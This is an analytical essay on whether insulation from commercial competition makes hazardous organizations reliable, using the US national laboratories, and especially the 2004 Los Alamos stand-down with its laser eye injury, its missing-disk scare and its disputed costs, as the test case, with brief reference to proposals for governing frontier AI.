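# Safety at the US national laboratories: does freedom from market competition make hazardous work reliable?

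## How the national laboratories are owned, run and overseen

The US national laboratories are 17 research sites that the Department of Energy (DOE) owns and funds. Their work ranges from particle physics and battery chemistry to the design of nuclear weapons, and some handle plutonium and other severe hazards. Most of their money comes from Congress, and no commercial rival can take away their main work by doing it faster or cheaper.

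That makes the laboratories a useful test of the common claim that commercial competition pushes organizations handling dangerous technology to cut corners on safety, so an organization without rivals is freer to be careful. The claim matters beyond nuclear work because some proposals to place frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) under a government or a consortium rely on it. Testing it on the laboratories requires knowing who owns, runs and oversees them, which is more complicated than the phrase "government laboratory" suggests.

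### What the 17 laboratories do

The system began with the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists designed the bombs at Los Alamos, an isolated site in New Mexico. A commission that reviewed the laboratories for Congress (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015) grouped them by the DOE office in charge of each. It counted ten science laboratories, three weapons laboratories and four under other DOE offices, one each for nuclear energy, fossil fuels, renewable energy and environmental cleanup. In fiscal year 2014, the 17 laboratories together had more than 55,000 staff and a budget of $14.3 billion, of which DOE supplied $11.7 billion. Ames, a materials laboratory in Iowa, had about 280 full-time staff, while Sandia, a weapons laboratory, had about 11,000.

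The Department of Energy (DOE) justifies the national laboratories on the grounds that they do work other institutions leave undone. According to the *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024), universities favor research by small groups of faculty and companies favor projects that pay off soon, whereas the laboratories take on problems that need many disciplines and many years. The department cites looking after the nuclear stockpile as a job that neither universities nor companies pursue.

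The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, come under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress created inside DOE and that began work in March 2000. In *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described how NNSA's sites divide the work. The three laboratories have the main responsibility for designing weapons and for the science behind them. Four production sites, which are not national laboratories, have the main responsibility for making and assembling weapon materials and components. Another site, in Nevada, carries out experiments.

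Los Alamos manufactures weapon parts as well as designing weapons. Its plutonium facility, PF-4, makes and tests pits, the fissile cores of nuclear weapons. In October 2024 NNSA produced the first pit for the W87-1 warhead that met the standard for the stockpile, as reported in Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives*. Plutonium is a major part of the site's work. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) counted 19 nuclear facilities there, and a single storage vault held more than 11,000 containers of nuclear material. Several laboratories outside NNSA also do nuclear security work, as Glauthier and colleagues noted, so the sponsoring office is only a rough guide to a laboratory's hazards. Los Alamos is still the obvious place to test how safely a laboratory without market rivals handles weapons material.

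### Who does what at Los Alamos

After the war, Congress argued over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, and in 1946 it gave the whole complex to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The government wanted to keep control of fissionable material and retain the scientists and engineers whom universities and companies had supplied during the war. It therefore adopted the contractor-operated arrangement, in which the government owns the site and a university, a company or a group of them manages and staffs it under contract. The Department of Energy (DOE) inherited the arrangement in 1977 and still uses it at 16 of the 17 laboratories. DOE reports that the model gets credit for the laboratories' "sustained vitality", though it is assessing its own system.

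The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which works mostly on fossil fuels. NETL (2025) describes itself as DOE's only government-owned, government-operated laboratory, though contractor staff work alongside its federal employees.

At Los Alamos the jobs divide as follows.

| Function | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Owning the site | DOE |
| Providing the money | Congress, through NNSA's budget |
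| Setting the mission and the production goals | NNSA and, above it, Congress and the military |
| Writing nuclear safety rules and penalizing breaches | DOE |
| Watching the work from day to day | NNSA's local field office |
| Hiring, training, paying and disciplining staff | The contractor |
| Running the facilities and writing work procedures | The contractor |
| Preparing the safety basis of each nuclear facility | The contractor, for DOE's approval |

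The safety basis in the last row is the approved analysis of a facility's hazards, together with the controls the operator must maintain. It is the nearest thing to a license that a DOE nuclear facility has. The same arrangement of contractor and federal office is also used outside weapons work. For example, the Ames fact sheet in the National Laboratories' *At a Glance* (2025) lists Iowa State University as the contractor and a DOE site office as the responsible federal body.

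The government reimburses the contractor for allowable costs, meaning those that the contract and federal rules permit, and it can also pay a fee that depends partly on performance. The contractor therefore does not bear the expense of a new ventilation system or a month of retraining, provided that NNSA has the funds and agrees to the spending. An ordinary company, by contrast, must recover its safety spending from its customers. The government's role in funding also makes the size of the safety budget partly a federal decision.

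NNSA has far fewer employees than its contractors. In 2026 GAO counted about 59,000 contractor employees at the eight government-owned sites of the weapons complex. NNSA's federal workforce fell from 1,991 to 1,755 between the first quarter of fiscal 2025 and the second quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Defense Daily's *GAO: NNSA Workforce Shrank Nearly 12% Amid Nuclear Modernization Push*. On those figures, there are more than 30 contractor employees for each federal one. At Los Alamos, the contractor employs both the workers who use gloveboxes (sealed cabinets with gloves set into the wall) and their supervisors.

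"Government-run" is therefore imprecise, though even careful writers use it. GAO's 2008 report described Los Alamos as operated by NNSA, then a few lines later named the contractor that managed it. "Privately run" would be no better, because two of the three members of the present contractor are state university systems and the third is a nonprofit. The federal government owns and funds the laboratory, sets its mission and supervises the contractor, which carries out the daily work. Either the government or the contractor can fail, and a failure by one is easy to blame on the other.

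The separation also allows DOE to fine a laboratory's operator, whereas a government department cannot easily fine itself. In October 2006 police found classified documents and a data drive in the home of a Los Alamos subcontractor. In response, DOE proposed civil penalties the next year of $3 million against the old operator and $300,000 against the new one.

Checks on the contractor come in layers. In *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations*, written for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, Matthews, McConnell and DiNunno (2004) described DOE's plan for the contractor to assess its own work, the local federal office to monitor the contractor, and headquarters to sample the work of both. They worried that the plan relied too heavily on the contractor's self-assessment.

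The Safety Board is an independent federal body that advises DOE on nuclear safety but cannot license a facility or fine an operator. It works through reports and formal recommendations. In May 2004, for example, it issued a recommendation on the oversight of hazardous nuclear operations, which DOE accepted that July.

### The operators of Los Alamos

Three contractors have run Los Alamos. The University of California ran it alone from the 1940s until June 2006. In 2003, DOE decided to open the contract to bids because of management problems that it believed the university had not fixed. Los Alamos National Security won the contract. According to GAO, the company's members were the engineering firm Bechtel National, the University of California, BWX Technologies and Washington Group International. ExchangeMonitor's *Triad to Take Over Los Alamos Today* (2018) called this period an experiment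 in running the laboratory as a for-profit business. NNSA ended the experiment early after a series of safety and management failures, although ExchangeMonitor reported that contract options could have extended it into 2026.

Triad National Security now runs Los Alamos National Laboratory. NNSA (2018) announced the award on June 8, 2018, and Triad took over on November 1. Triad is owned in equal shares by its three founding members, which are Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit research organization; the Texas A&M University System; and the University of California (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Triad takes the helm*, 2018). Its subcontractors include industrial firms such as Fluor. The contract was for five years, with five one-year options (Texas A&M University, *Triad National Security takes the helm at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, 2018). In December 2022, NNSA exercised all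 five options at once, extending the contract to November 1, 2028 (Leone, *LANL prime is latest to have entire option package picked up*, 2022).

Much stayed the same through the changes of 2006 and 2018, including the site, the owner, the material in the vaults and the involvement of the University of California. Comparing the three periods can therefore support only modest conclusions about whether nonprofit or for-profit operators are safer.

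Operators can face competition for the contract to run a laboratory, which differs from competition for customers. This competition is uneven across the system, so some operators can expect to stay for decades while others must plan for a rival's bid. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years* reports that NNSA extended a Honeywell subsidiary's contract for Sandia to as late as April 2037 without seeking other offers. In July 2026 DOE renewed its contract for Argonne, a science laboratory near Chicago, with the company that has held it since 2006, according to the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC*. Bennet (2026), *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027*, reports that NNSA asked for bids in February 2026 to run the Savannah River Site, a South Carolina production site under the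 same type of contract, and was still reviewing them in August.

### Two theories of accidents

The absence of accidents is too crude a standard for judging whether a laboratory is reliable, because even a careless site will have few accidents if it does little dangerous work. Matthews and colleagues made this point about the weapons complex, where risk fell at the end of the Cold War partly because practices had improved and partly because less work was being done. Two schools of research offer better standards, but they disagree with each other.

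A high-reliability organization is one that runs a hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than would be expected from the number it could have had. The idea comes from Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, whose group spent many hours watching people work in nuclear power plants, on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control. As a rough test, Roberts proposed counting the times an organization could have failed catastrophically and did not. If the count is in the tens of thousands, the organization qualifies. Matthews and colleagues used this research to list traits that such organizations share. Both the staff and the managers who make the decisions have deep technical knowledge. A central authority controls technical standards and any waivers from them, but the people on the spot can act on their own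 judgment when something unexpected happens. The organizations build in backups and keep questioning their own practices even when nothing has gone wrong. These traits are a theory of how reliability comes about, whereas the definition concerns results, so a laboratory could write every trait into its manuals and still fail Roberts's test.

Normal accident theory is more pessimistic. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it in the 1980s from his study of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that systems are prone to disaster when they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot make out at the time. Tight coupling means that a process, once started, runs quickly to its end, with little slack in which to stop it. Perrow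 argued that in a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine into a large failure, however good the managers are. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent. Matthews and colleagues placed nuclear weapons, nuclear facilities and tanks of radioactive waste among the systems prone to such accidents.

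The two schools disagree less than they seem to. On Matthews and colleagues' reading, both hold that strong safety organization and active management are necessary but may not be enough. They differ on whether good management can prevent catastrophe indefinitely. An unpredictable chain of failures at a laboratory would support Perrow's theory, but would be little help in judging whether the owner or the operator had been careless. By contrast, nothing in Perrow's theory makes it inevitable that a worker will put more plutonium in one place than the posted limit allows, and a high-reliability organization ought to catch such a lapse early and seldom repeat it.

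Los Alamos has a public owner, public money and no market to lose, so it is insulated from the pressure of commercial rivals. If competition is what makes hazardous organizations cut corners, this insulation should have made Los Alamos one of the most reliable of them. The test is whether it has handled plutonium with far fewer serious failures than one would expect given how many opportunities it has had for them.

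## The argument that freedom from competition makes reliability possible

The case for expecting Los Alamos to be reliable depends on what insulation means and how it could make an organization safer. In the argument about competition, insulation means freedom from the pressure of commercial rivals. In ordinary use, "free from competition" can describe at least five arrangements, and an organization can have some without the others.

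### Five meanings of insulation

Public ownership means that the government owns the organization or its site. It does not guarantee public funding or freedom from competition. The US Postal Service, for example, belongs to the federal government but is funded mainly by postage and competes with private carriers for parcels.

Public funding means that taxpayers cover the costs. Thiokol built the space shuttle's booster rockets with money from NASA but remained a private company.

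Before 1996, households in California could not choose their electricity supplier, so the state's electricity companies did not compete for customers, even though the largest had private shareholders. *The Resilient Organization* (Boin and van Eeten, 2013) describes a system in which large utilities owned the power stations and transmission lines, and cost-based regulation governed retail prices.

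Freedom from contract competition means that nobody else can bid to run a laboratory. Los Alamos lost this freedom in 2003, although its owner, funding and main customer stayed the same. Sandia's operator still has it.

Freedom from competition can also mean not racing a foreign or sister institution. NASA in the 1960s was publicly owned and funded and had no commercial competitor for the Moon, but it was trying to get there before the Soviet Union and before the decade ended. Boin and van Eeten link that deadline, and the need to save money, to NASA's adoption of a philosophy of "calculated risk".

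Of these five, the argument strictly requires only the absence of rivals for customers. Public ownership and public funding matter at Los Alamos because they bring that about. A defender of the argument could still object that bidding for the contract makes Los Alamos a poor test of it, because an operator that fears losing its contract might behave like a firm that fears losing its customers. This objection is weaker for the decades before 2003, when the University of California ran the laboratory without having to outbid anyone.

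### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Safety costs money and time.
2. An organization that pays those costs loses business to rivals that do not.
3. Without rivals, the organization no longer suffers for paying them.
4. Its managers then spend the money and time they have gained on safety.

If all four hold, an organization without commercial rivals will be safer than a similar one that has them. Someone who accepts only the first three can still say insulation from competition makes reliability possible, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it makes reliability likely.

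Safety costs money and time, at least at first. In the 1950s and 1960s, most of NASA's centers took up systems engineering, which uses design reviews and organized communication to keep the parts of a large project consistent. Engineers also added backup components and tested hardware under harsh conditions. According to ASK Magazine (2013), a NASA publication, such measures generally cut the failure rate of robotic spacecraft from around 50 percent to between 5 and 10 percent. All of them take staff and months of work. Electricity grids have a similar cost, because someone has to pay for an operating reserve of generating capacity that may not be used.

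The premise is weaker over a longer period. A destroyed shuttle costs far more than a delayed launch, so an owner who counts the cost of accidents may find that safety pays for itself. But the delay appears in this year's accounts, and the accident, if it happens at all, may not happen for twenty years.

A careful organization can lose business if its rivals avoid the costs of being careful. An airline that grounds an aircraft for an extra inspection loses fares to a competitor that keeps flying, unless the law requires the competitor to do the same inspection. Rules that apply to all competitors can therefore remove much of the advantage of spending less on safety, without ending competition. The argument also leaves out that competition lets customers abandon a company after an accident. An organization whose customers have no alternative doesn't face that penalty.

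Markets can also endanger a service without punishing anyone for being careful. After California opened its electricity system to competing generators in 1996, the new California Independent System Operator took charge of the high-voltage grid. During the crisis of 2000 and 2001, generators held back capacity to raise prices. About 10,000 megawatts of a peak load of 40,000 went unscheduled until the last moment, although the operator's staff expected to settle 99 percent of the planning in advance. The generators were profiting from scarcity, not undercutting a careful competitor, and better market rules might have dealt with the problem.

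Freedom from competition removes only the penalties that competitors impose. The shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, is a good test because it had no commercial competitor for its work. The *Challenger* disaster of 1986 is a less clear case because the shuttle had also been launching commercial satellites, in competition with Europe's Ariane rocket. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported intense schedule pressure from what it called an artificial requirement to deliver Node 2, a connecting module, to the International Space Station by a certain date. No customer would have gone to another supplier if the module had arrived late.

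This was production pressure, or pressure to meet output or schedule goals at the expense of safety, and it arose within a public program. Boin and van Eeten described NASA's core challenge as having always been to satisfy high expectations with too little money and time. An agency in that position may lack spare money and time even if it has no competitors. The argument assumes that ending competition frees up both, but whoever controls the budget can take them back, and the national laboratories also have budgets and deadlines.

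### What managers do with slack

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that managers will use any slack to improve safety. They could use it to produce more, to pursue prestigious work, or to make life more comfortable for themselves and their staff. A lack of competitors gives them no particular reason to choose safety over these, so someone with the authority to insist on safety has to want it more than the alternatives.

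Managers also differ in their aims and influence. Silbey (2009), reviewing research on safety culture, criticized talk of such culture for leaving out unequal power and the competing, often legitimate, interests within an organization. Her criticism also applies to slack, since a production manager, a research director and a safety officer may each have a good use for the same spare million dollars, and who gets it will depend partly on their relative influence.

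In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents and close calls in the US nuclear forces. The military commands that handled the weapons had public money, no commercial rivals and good reason to fear an accident. Sagan nevertheless found a history of dangerous incidents, and he argued that organizational politics, including the wish to protect reputations, hindered learning from them. His cases count against the view that a public purpose determines how an organization uses its freedom from competition. They are weaker evidence about the effects of slack, because forces on alert during the Cold War were under heavy pressure even without commercial rivals.

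Even an organization that devotes time and expertise to safety may not achieve it. The shuttle program, for example, had an elaborate procedure for handling hazards. Engineers had to eliminate each hazard before launch or make an engineering case that it was an acceptable risk. A flight readiness review then passed the most serious anomalies up to senior managers. Without an acceptable case, NASA had to delay the launch, and it had a history of doing so.

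The day before *Challenger*'s last flight in January 1986, a few Thiokol engineers suspected that the O-rings, which sealed joints in the booster rockets, would not work properly in the cold, but they did not have the data to prove it. They hurriedly put together a case that contained conflicting evidence, and the NASA engineers who heard it were appalled by the reasoning. Thiokol's engineers saw their mistakes and agreed to the launch, although they were still worried, and the seals failed and the crew died.

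Much the same thing happened in 2003, after debris struck *Columbia* during its launch. Boeing assessed the damage with software meant for a different kind of analysis, and the engineers who ran it were not sufficiently qualified. The team studying the damage told managers that its limited analysis had not shown a threat to the flight, though its presentation noted many uncertainties. Two days later a senior engineer wrote that the team had probably left the shuttle manager with the impression that no questions remained.

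Boin and van Eeten concluded that NASA had followed its safety procedures on both occasions, and that the procedures made no allowance for a respected engineer's doubts unless data supported them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was more critical of the people involved, calling the attitudes of shuttle managers and engineers overconfident and often bureaucratic. It also described a safety culture that relied on what was left of a once robust program. If the board was right, slack might have helped by restoring what the safety program had lost. But if Boin and van Eeten were right, spending more on the same reviews could have produced more paperwork without changing the decision to fly.

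Spending more on reliability may not help either, because reliability and safety are different properties. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) criticize both schools of accident research for confusing the two. During the crisis, California's grid operator was remarkably reliable, keeping blackouts to roughly the level of previous years. But it did so by working closer to a collapse of the grid than it ever had before. On 38 occasions it ran with a reserve of 1.5 percent or less, when the standard was at least 7 percent. A laboratory could likewise use its slack to avoid missing deliveries rather than to make its work safer.

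### Who makes the claim

The cases that founded the research on high-reliability organizations were mostly sheltered from competition, so it is easy to read the claim about competition into that research. The aircraft carriers belonged to the Navy and the air traffic control centers to the federal government. American nuclear plants in the 1980s generally belonged to utilities whose regulators let them recover their costs from customers who had no alternative. But the researchers chose these organizations because they seemed to perform well, so the cases cannot show whether shelter from competition contributed to their success.

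The researchers' conclusions were about how such organizations work internally. Boin and van Eeten's summary of the findings, including those of La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991), overlaps heavily with the traits that Matthews and colleagues listed. It adds a clear awareness of the events that must never happen and a culture of individual responsibility for safety. It does not cover ownership, funding or rivals. Boin and van Eeten acknowledged that their article had largely ignored which outside relations help or hinder an organization under stress. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay that takes its description of the approach from Sagan, has a similar emphasis. It recommends looking for behavioral, organizational and regulatory dysfunctions in high-risk industries. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a set of rough notes on whether developers of advanced AI could learn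 from this research, borrows advice about tracking failures and deferring to expertise but does not argue that the developers need protection from competitors.

Paul Schulman, a political scientist who has studied these organizations for decades, comes closer to the claim. Schulman (2021) argues that the public's steady dread of certain events, such as a release of radiation or a collision between airliners, gives the organizations that manage these hazards "strong and stable financial, political and regulatory foundations." With such support, managers can put preventing catastrophe ahead of efficiency and even of short-term service. For example, control room staff can shut down a reactor when conditions go beyond what anyone has analyzed, and a pilot can refuse to fly.

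In Schulman's account, public fear of a hazard shelters organizations by bringing money and rules. Organizations can have this shelter and still face competition. Commercial aviation is one of his examples, and airlines compete hard for passengers. His account also suggests a weakness that public ownership would not fix, since a hazard that few outsiders know about is unlikely to attract the same support.

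Schulman had earlier disputed whether NASA belonged among high-reliability organizations. The Columbia board had compared the shuttle program's practices with those of organizations that put reliable results ahead of economy and schedule, and concluded that it fell short. In *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, Boin and Schulman (2008) replied that the board had misread the research. They argued that NASA's human spaceflight programs had never been a high-reliability organization and could not have become one, and they proposed judging NASA as a "reliability-seeking" organization instead.

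Schulman's 2021 essay helps explain why. High-reliability organizations, he writes, manage technical systems that they understand well, from physical principles and long operating experience, so their staff can agree on what counts as an error. An experimental spacecraft does not meet that condition. Public money and the absence of rivals cannot supply the missing experience, although they may give an organization time to gain it.

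Perrow's normal accident theory gives a different reason to doubt that freedom from competition is enough to make hazardous work reliable. Removing a plant's competitors does not make the plant less complex or less tightly coupled. Using spare resources to add backups can even make the plant less safe, because each backup is another part that can interact with the others in unforeseen ways.

Schulman is less fatalistic. He argues that the disasters at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig came from errors that people could have foreseen and in some cases did foresee, though their warnings did not reach or persuade those who could have acted. Three Mile Island belonged to regulated utilities and Chernobyl to the Soviet state. Only Deepwater Horizon was run by companies competing in an open market. Three notorious accidents can't show how often each kind of organization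 fails, but they do show that an organization can neglect a warning, with catastrophic results, even when it has no competitors.

### What would count for and against it

Two versions of the claim remain, and testing them requires different evidence. Insulation is *sufficient* for reliability if every insulated organization is reliable, and *necessary* if no organization can be reliable without it. The table gives the four possible cases.

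| | Reliable organization | Unreliable organization |
|---|---|---|
| **Insulated from commercial rivals** | Fits both claims and proves neither | Refutes sufficiency and leaves necessity untouched |
| **Fully exposed to commercial rivals** | Refutes necessity and leaves sufficiency untouched | Fits both claims and proves neither |

An unreliable public laboratory therefore shows that removing competition was not enough to make it reliable, not that competition is harmless. Similarly, a private company's carelessness does not show that public ownership would have made it careful, though people often use corporate disasters to argue this.

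NASA was free from market competition when it lost *Columbia*, so such freedom does not guarantee reliability. Few people would claim that it does, and it is more reasonable to claim that it makes reliability more likely. One bad laboratory is only some evidence against that claim. Testing it properly would require the rate of serious failures in both rows of the table, for organizations doing comparably dangerous work. The early studies of high reliability cannot provide those rates, because they began with organizations that had succeeded.

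Whether reliability requires freedom from competition is harder to test, because a counterexample must be both reliable and exposed to rivals. California's grid operator does not qualify because, although the market around it broke down, no other company could take over the grid by running it more cheaply. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* relays a report that serious safety events fell to zero over nine years after a hospital program adopted high-reliability methods, and American hospitals often compete for patients. This would be a strong counterexample if it held up, but the notes express open disbelief at the figure, and what counted as a serious event depended partly on a "standard of care" that could shift.

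Commercial aviation is the better candidate. Airlines have rivals on most busy routes, and Schulman treats the industry as one that manages its hazards to a very high standard. Someone who thinks reliability requires freedom from competition can answer that airlines do not face full competition, because they all fly under the same safety rules and a public agency directs the traffic. But if a common regulator counts as insulation from competition, then private companies competing for customers can have it, and the case for removing rivals or for public ownership is much weaker. On this reading, an organization needs protection from being undercut by someone less careful, which either a monopoly or a rule that every competitor has to obey can provide.

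Some insulated organizations also have good reputations. The usual example is Naval Reactors, which oversees the Navy's nuclear propulsion. Los Alamos is insulated too, so a poor record there would weaken the claim that insulation produces reliability. But it would not show whether the laboratory would have done even worse if it had faced a competitor for its plutonium work.

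## The 2004 stand-down at Los Alamos

On July 16, 2004, the director of Los Alamos, G. Peter Nanos, stopped nearly all work at the laboratory in a stand-down, a suspension that lets managers review safety or security before work resumes. The last activities did not return to normal until May 27, 2005. Throughout, the University of California still ran the laboratory and the federal government continued to fund it. The episode is therefore a test of whether an organization without rivals will put safety ahead of output, and how well it looks after safety before a crisis.

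### Missing disks and an injured student

On July 7, staff reported two classified computer disks missing. Two days later, the laboratory suspended many operations with nuclear materials at its critical experiments facility because of a breach of safety requirements, according to GAO's *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). On the morning of July 14, Nanos held a compulsory all-staff meeting to stress the importance of following safety and security procedures. About an hour later, a laser injured an undergraduate's eye.

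Odom, one of the investigators, described the accident in *Los Alamos Laser Eye Injury Investigation*. The student and her supervisor, a prize-winning scientist with 23 years at Los Alamos, were trying to see soil particles suspended in a sealed chamber. He intended to light them with only the flash lamp of a powerful laser. The investigators measured the lamp's light at 4 percent of the exposure limit for the eye, which would have been safe. But the laser itself was firing, and in the modes they tested it delivered either 840 or 1,040 times the limit. Neither of them was wearing eye protection. The supervisor looked into the chamber, said he could see the particles and invited the student to look too. The beam made a hole in her retina, and she permanently lost the central vision in her left eye.

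The supervisor told the laboratory's clinic that the laser had been off, so the clinic at first diagnosed a detached retina unrelated to the student's work. Senior managers did not learn of a laser injury until late the next day. By then the supervisor had given her a safety document that she should have signed before the experiment and asked her to backdate it by more than two weeks. He asked a second student to do the same.

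The laboratory's own report, *LANL Investigation of a Laser Eye Injury* by Tarantino, Derkacs and colleagues, blamed both the supervisor's unsafe habits and the laboratory's failure to monitor him. A co-worker had repeatedly reminded him to wear eye protection but had not told managers when he ignored the advice. The managers had not visited the room while the lasers were running. They assumed he worked safely because he had a good scientific reputation and no record of accidents. Odom added that both students had taken the online safety course and knew they should wear eye protection, but stopped wearing it after watching the supervisor work without it.

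It is less clear how much the injury influenced the decision to stop the whole laboratory. According to GAO's chronology, Nanos consulted NNSA about a general stand-down on July 15, the day he suspended all work with classified disks and similar media. Odom wrote that Nanos learned of the injury on the morning of July 16 and promptly ordered the stand-down. If both accounts are right, Nanos was planning to stop the laboratory before he heard about the student.

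### The disks had never existed

By mid-August, news reports were attributing the apparent loss of the disks to a mix-up over bar codes, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). DOE reached the same conclusion in a memorandum of January 21, 2005, which Mason quoted in *'Missing' top-secret Los Alamos disks never existed*. Staff had entered bar codes for disks they expected to create but never created. A separate FBI investigation supported the finding, according to CBS News' *'Missing' Nuke Disks Never Existed*.

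No secrets had been lost, but GAO reported that the employees responsible later falsified inventory records to hide their mistake. Los Alamos officials said the falsification set the case apart from earlier reports of missing media. The laboratory fired four people and punished eight others over the disks and the laser injury, according to Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004). The laser scientist was among those fired and was preparing to appeal.

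The error also showed that the laboratory could not readily say what classified material it held. Before an inventory that followed earlier losses in late 2003, Los Alamos had more than 80,000 pieces of classified removable media; afterward it had about 35,000. Although the missing disks that helped cause the stand-down had never existed, the laboratory used the stand-down to fix this weakness. It destroyed another 15,000 pieces and moved the rest into 20 central libraries run by security specialists.

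### How good was the evidence of a decline?

Senior managers told GAO that the stand-down was a response to a longer decline in safety and security that began in fiscal 2002. The laboratory recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental occurrences in the year to June 2004, up 21 percent from 81 in fiscal 2002, but two counts are weak evidence of a trend. If the underlying rate had not changed and the events were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

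The comparison also omits the nine months between the two periods. It counts a release of airborne radiation and a discharge of raw sewage as one occurrence each, and it does not adjust for how much hazardous work the laboratory did. An increase in reports can even be a good sign, if staff have become more willing to report. A low count would have given little reassurance at a laboratory where a scientist had just told a clinic that his laser was off.

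The individual incidents are more persuasive. The laboratory's list, which GAO reproduced, contains eleven from April 2003 to July 2004. Plutonium contaminated two employees during a routine inventory in August 2003. In September, subcontractor employees working on an electrical cabinet narrowly escaped death or serious injury. In March 2004, a mobile crane struck an overhead power line and nearly killed several workers. Without a similar list for earlier years, these incidents don't show that safety at Los Alamos was getting worse, but they do show that the laser injury was not an isolated lapse.

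The manager of NNSA's local office, who had arrived in April 2004, had reached a similar view. He considered the safety culture much less rigorous than at other DOE sites. Before July, he and the laboratory's managers had discussed a series of short stand-downs at individual facilities but had not agreed on a plan.

### The restart

The laboratory and NNSA divided the work into 384 activities and rated each by the harm an accident or security breach could cause. They rated 341 low-risk, including administration and unclassified computing. Another 25 were moderate-risk, such as light laboratory work, and 18 were high-risk, including work with nuclear materials or classified media.

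Low-risk work could resume once supervisors had met each employee individually, staff had completed some reading and training, and a senior laboratory manager had approved it. Staff had to assess their own moderate-risk and high-risk activities, and a board of laboratory managers and NNSA officials then reviewed the assessments. High-risk activities also needed an independent review of the facility. The laboratory's director and NNSA's local manager both had to approve each restart, and the deputy secretary of energy also had to approve work with classified media.

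The assessments found 430 concerns that staff had to fix before work resumed, about one in eight of the total, and 3,047 that could wait until afterward. Three-quarters of the low-risk activities had permission to resume by July 31, 2004, and all of them did by August 18, but higher-risk activities took much longer.

| Date | Moderate-risk activities approved | High-risk activities approved |
|---|---|---|
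| October 25, 2004 | 83% | 21% |
| December 16, 2004 | 100% | 47% |
| February 3, 2005 | 100% | 78% |
| May 27, 2005 | 100% | 100% |

Some hazardous work never stopped. The laboratory and NNSA exempted activities they considered critical to the mission or necessary for the site's safety and security, though these still had to pass the reviews and NNSA watched them more closely. Explosive tests for weapons programs, for example, continued on these terms and were among the last activities to return to normal oversight. Nanos's order thus put safety ahead of most of the laboratory's output, but not ahead of the deadlines the laboratory and NNSA cared about most.

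### One stand-down, two prices

The laboratory estimated the cost of the stand-down at $121 million, while NNSA calculated an upper bound of $370 million. Both counted the pay of staff whose work had stopped, but they differed over when to stop counting it.

GAO illustrated the difference with an imaginary unit whose staff cost $10,000 a day and spend 40 percent of their time on low-risk work, 50 percent on moderate-risk work and 10 percent on high-risk work. The laboratory would have counted only the share of that cost that went to work still suspended, while NNSA would have counted the full $10,000 a day until all of the unit's work had resumed.

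| Work still suspended | Laboratory's daily count | NNSA's daily count |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Moderate-risk and high-risk | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| High-risk only | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The gap between the laboratory's count and NNSA's grows when a small amount of high-risk work stays suspended for a long time. Suppose the unit spends 20 working days fully stopped, 60 with its low-risk work running and 100 with only its high-risk work suspended. The laboratory would count $660,000 and NNSA $1.8 million. Something like this happened at Los Alamos, where 26 of roughly 375 units did not fully resume work until after January 28, 2005.

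This difference explains only about half of the gap between the two totals. The laboratory counted $74 million in pay for its research programs and NNSA counted $196 million. Most of the rest came from overheads such as management and administration. NNSA added $154 million for the support the suspended programs would normally have paid for. The laboratory counted $23 million because it stopped including support staff once they were back at work, even if the programs they supported were still suspended. GAO calculated that including the omitted costs would have raised the laboratory's figure to about $155 million.

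Both totals are estimates, because the laboratory did not record how much time employees spent on the stand-down. NNSA told the laboratory on July 30, 2004, to track the costs, but the laboratory's finance chief said that doing so would have required more than 4,000 new accounting codes and distracted staff from the restart. The laboratory relied on managers' estimates instead. When NNSA later asked for corrected time records going back to October, the laboratory replied that producing them would take 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million. It set up separate accounts in January 2005, after most activities had resumed. According to GAO, NNSA told Los Alamos and its six other main contractor-operated sites in March 2006 to use separate cost codes in any future stand-down.

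NNSA officials acknowledged that their figure was too high, because many people it counted as idle had been back at work for months. The laboratory's figure was probably too low. It left out, for example, the time of the restart board's 15 members, who spent four months or more on its work. Neither NNSA nor the laboratory separately counted the later cost of fixing the 3,047 less urgent concerns, or of delays that might still emerge.

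### Who paid

Taxpayers paid for nearly all of the stand-down, because NNSA and the laboratory's other sponsors kept covering the university's costs. NNSA at first questioned whether the laboratory had the authority to order a stand-down, but later accepted that running the site prudently could include stopping work until it was safe. Physics Today put the cost to taxpayers at $4 million to $5 million a day. A laboratory spokesman told the magazine that the stand-down had added nothing to the cost of normal operations. Both accounts can be true, because the government was paying roughly the same wages for much less of the usual work.

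In April 2005 NNSA gave notice that it intended to refuse to cover $14.3 million in costs: $8 million for staff in the first two days of the stand-down, and $6.3 million for subcontractors' claims and other extra costs. NNSA considered the staff costs unallowable and the subcontractors' claims poorly explained, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005). The university replied in June that its employees had worked on relevant tasks during those two days. The two sides were still negotiating when GAO issued its report in November, so it was not yet settled whether the university would bear any of these costs.

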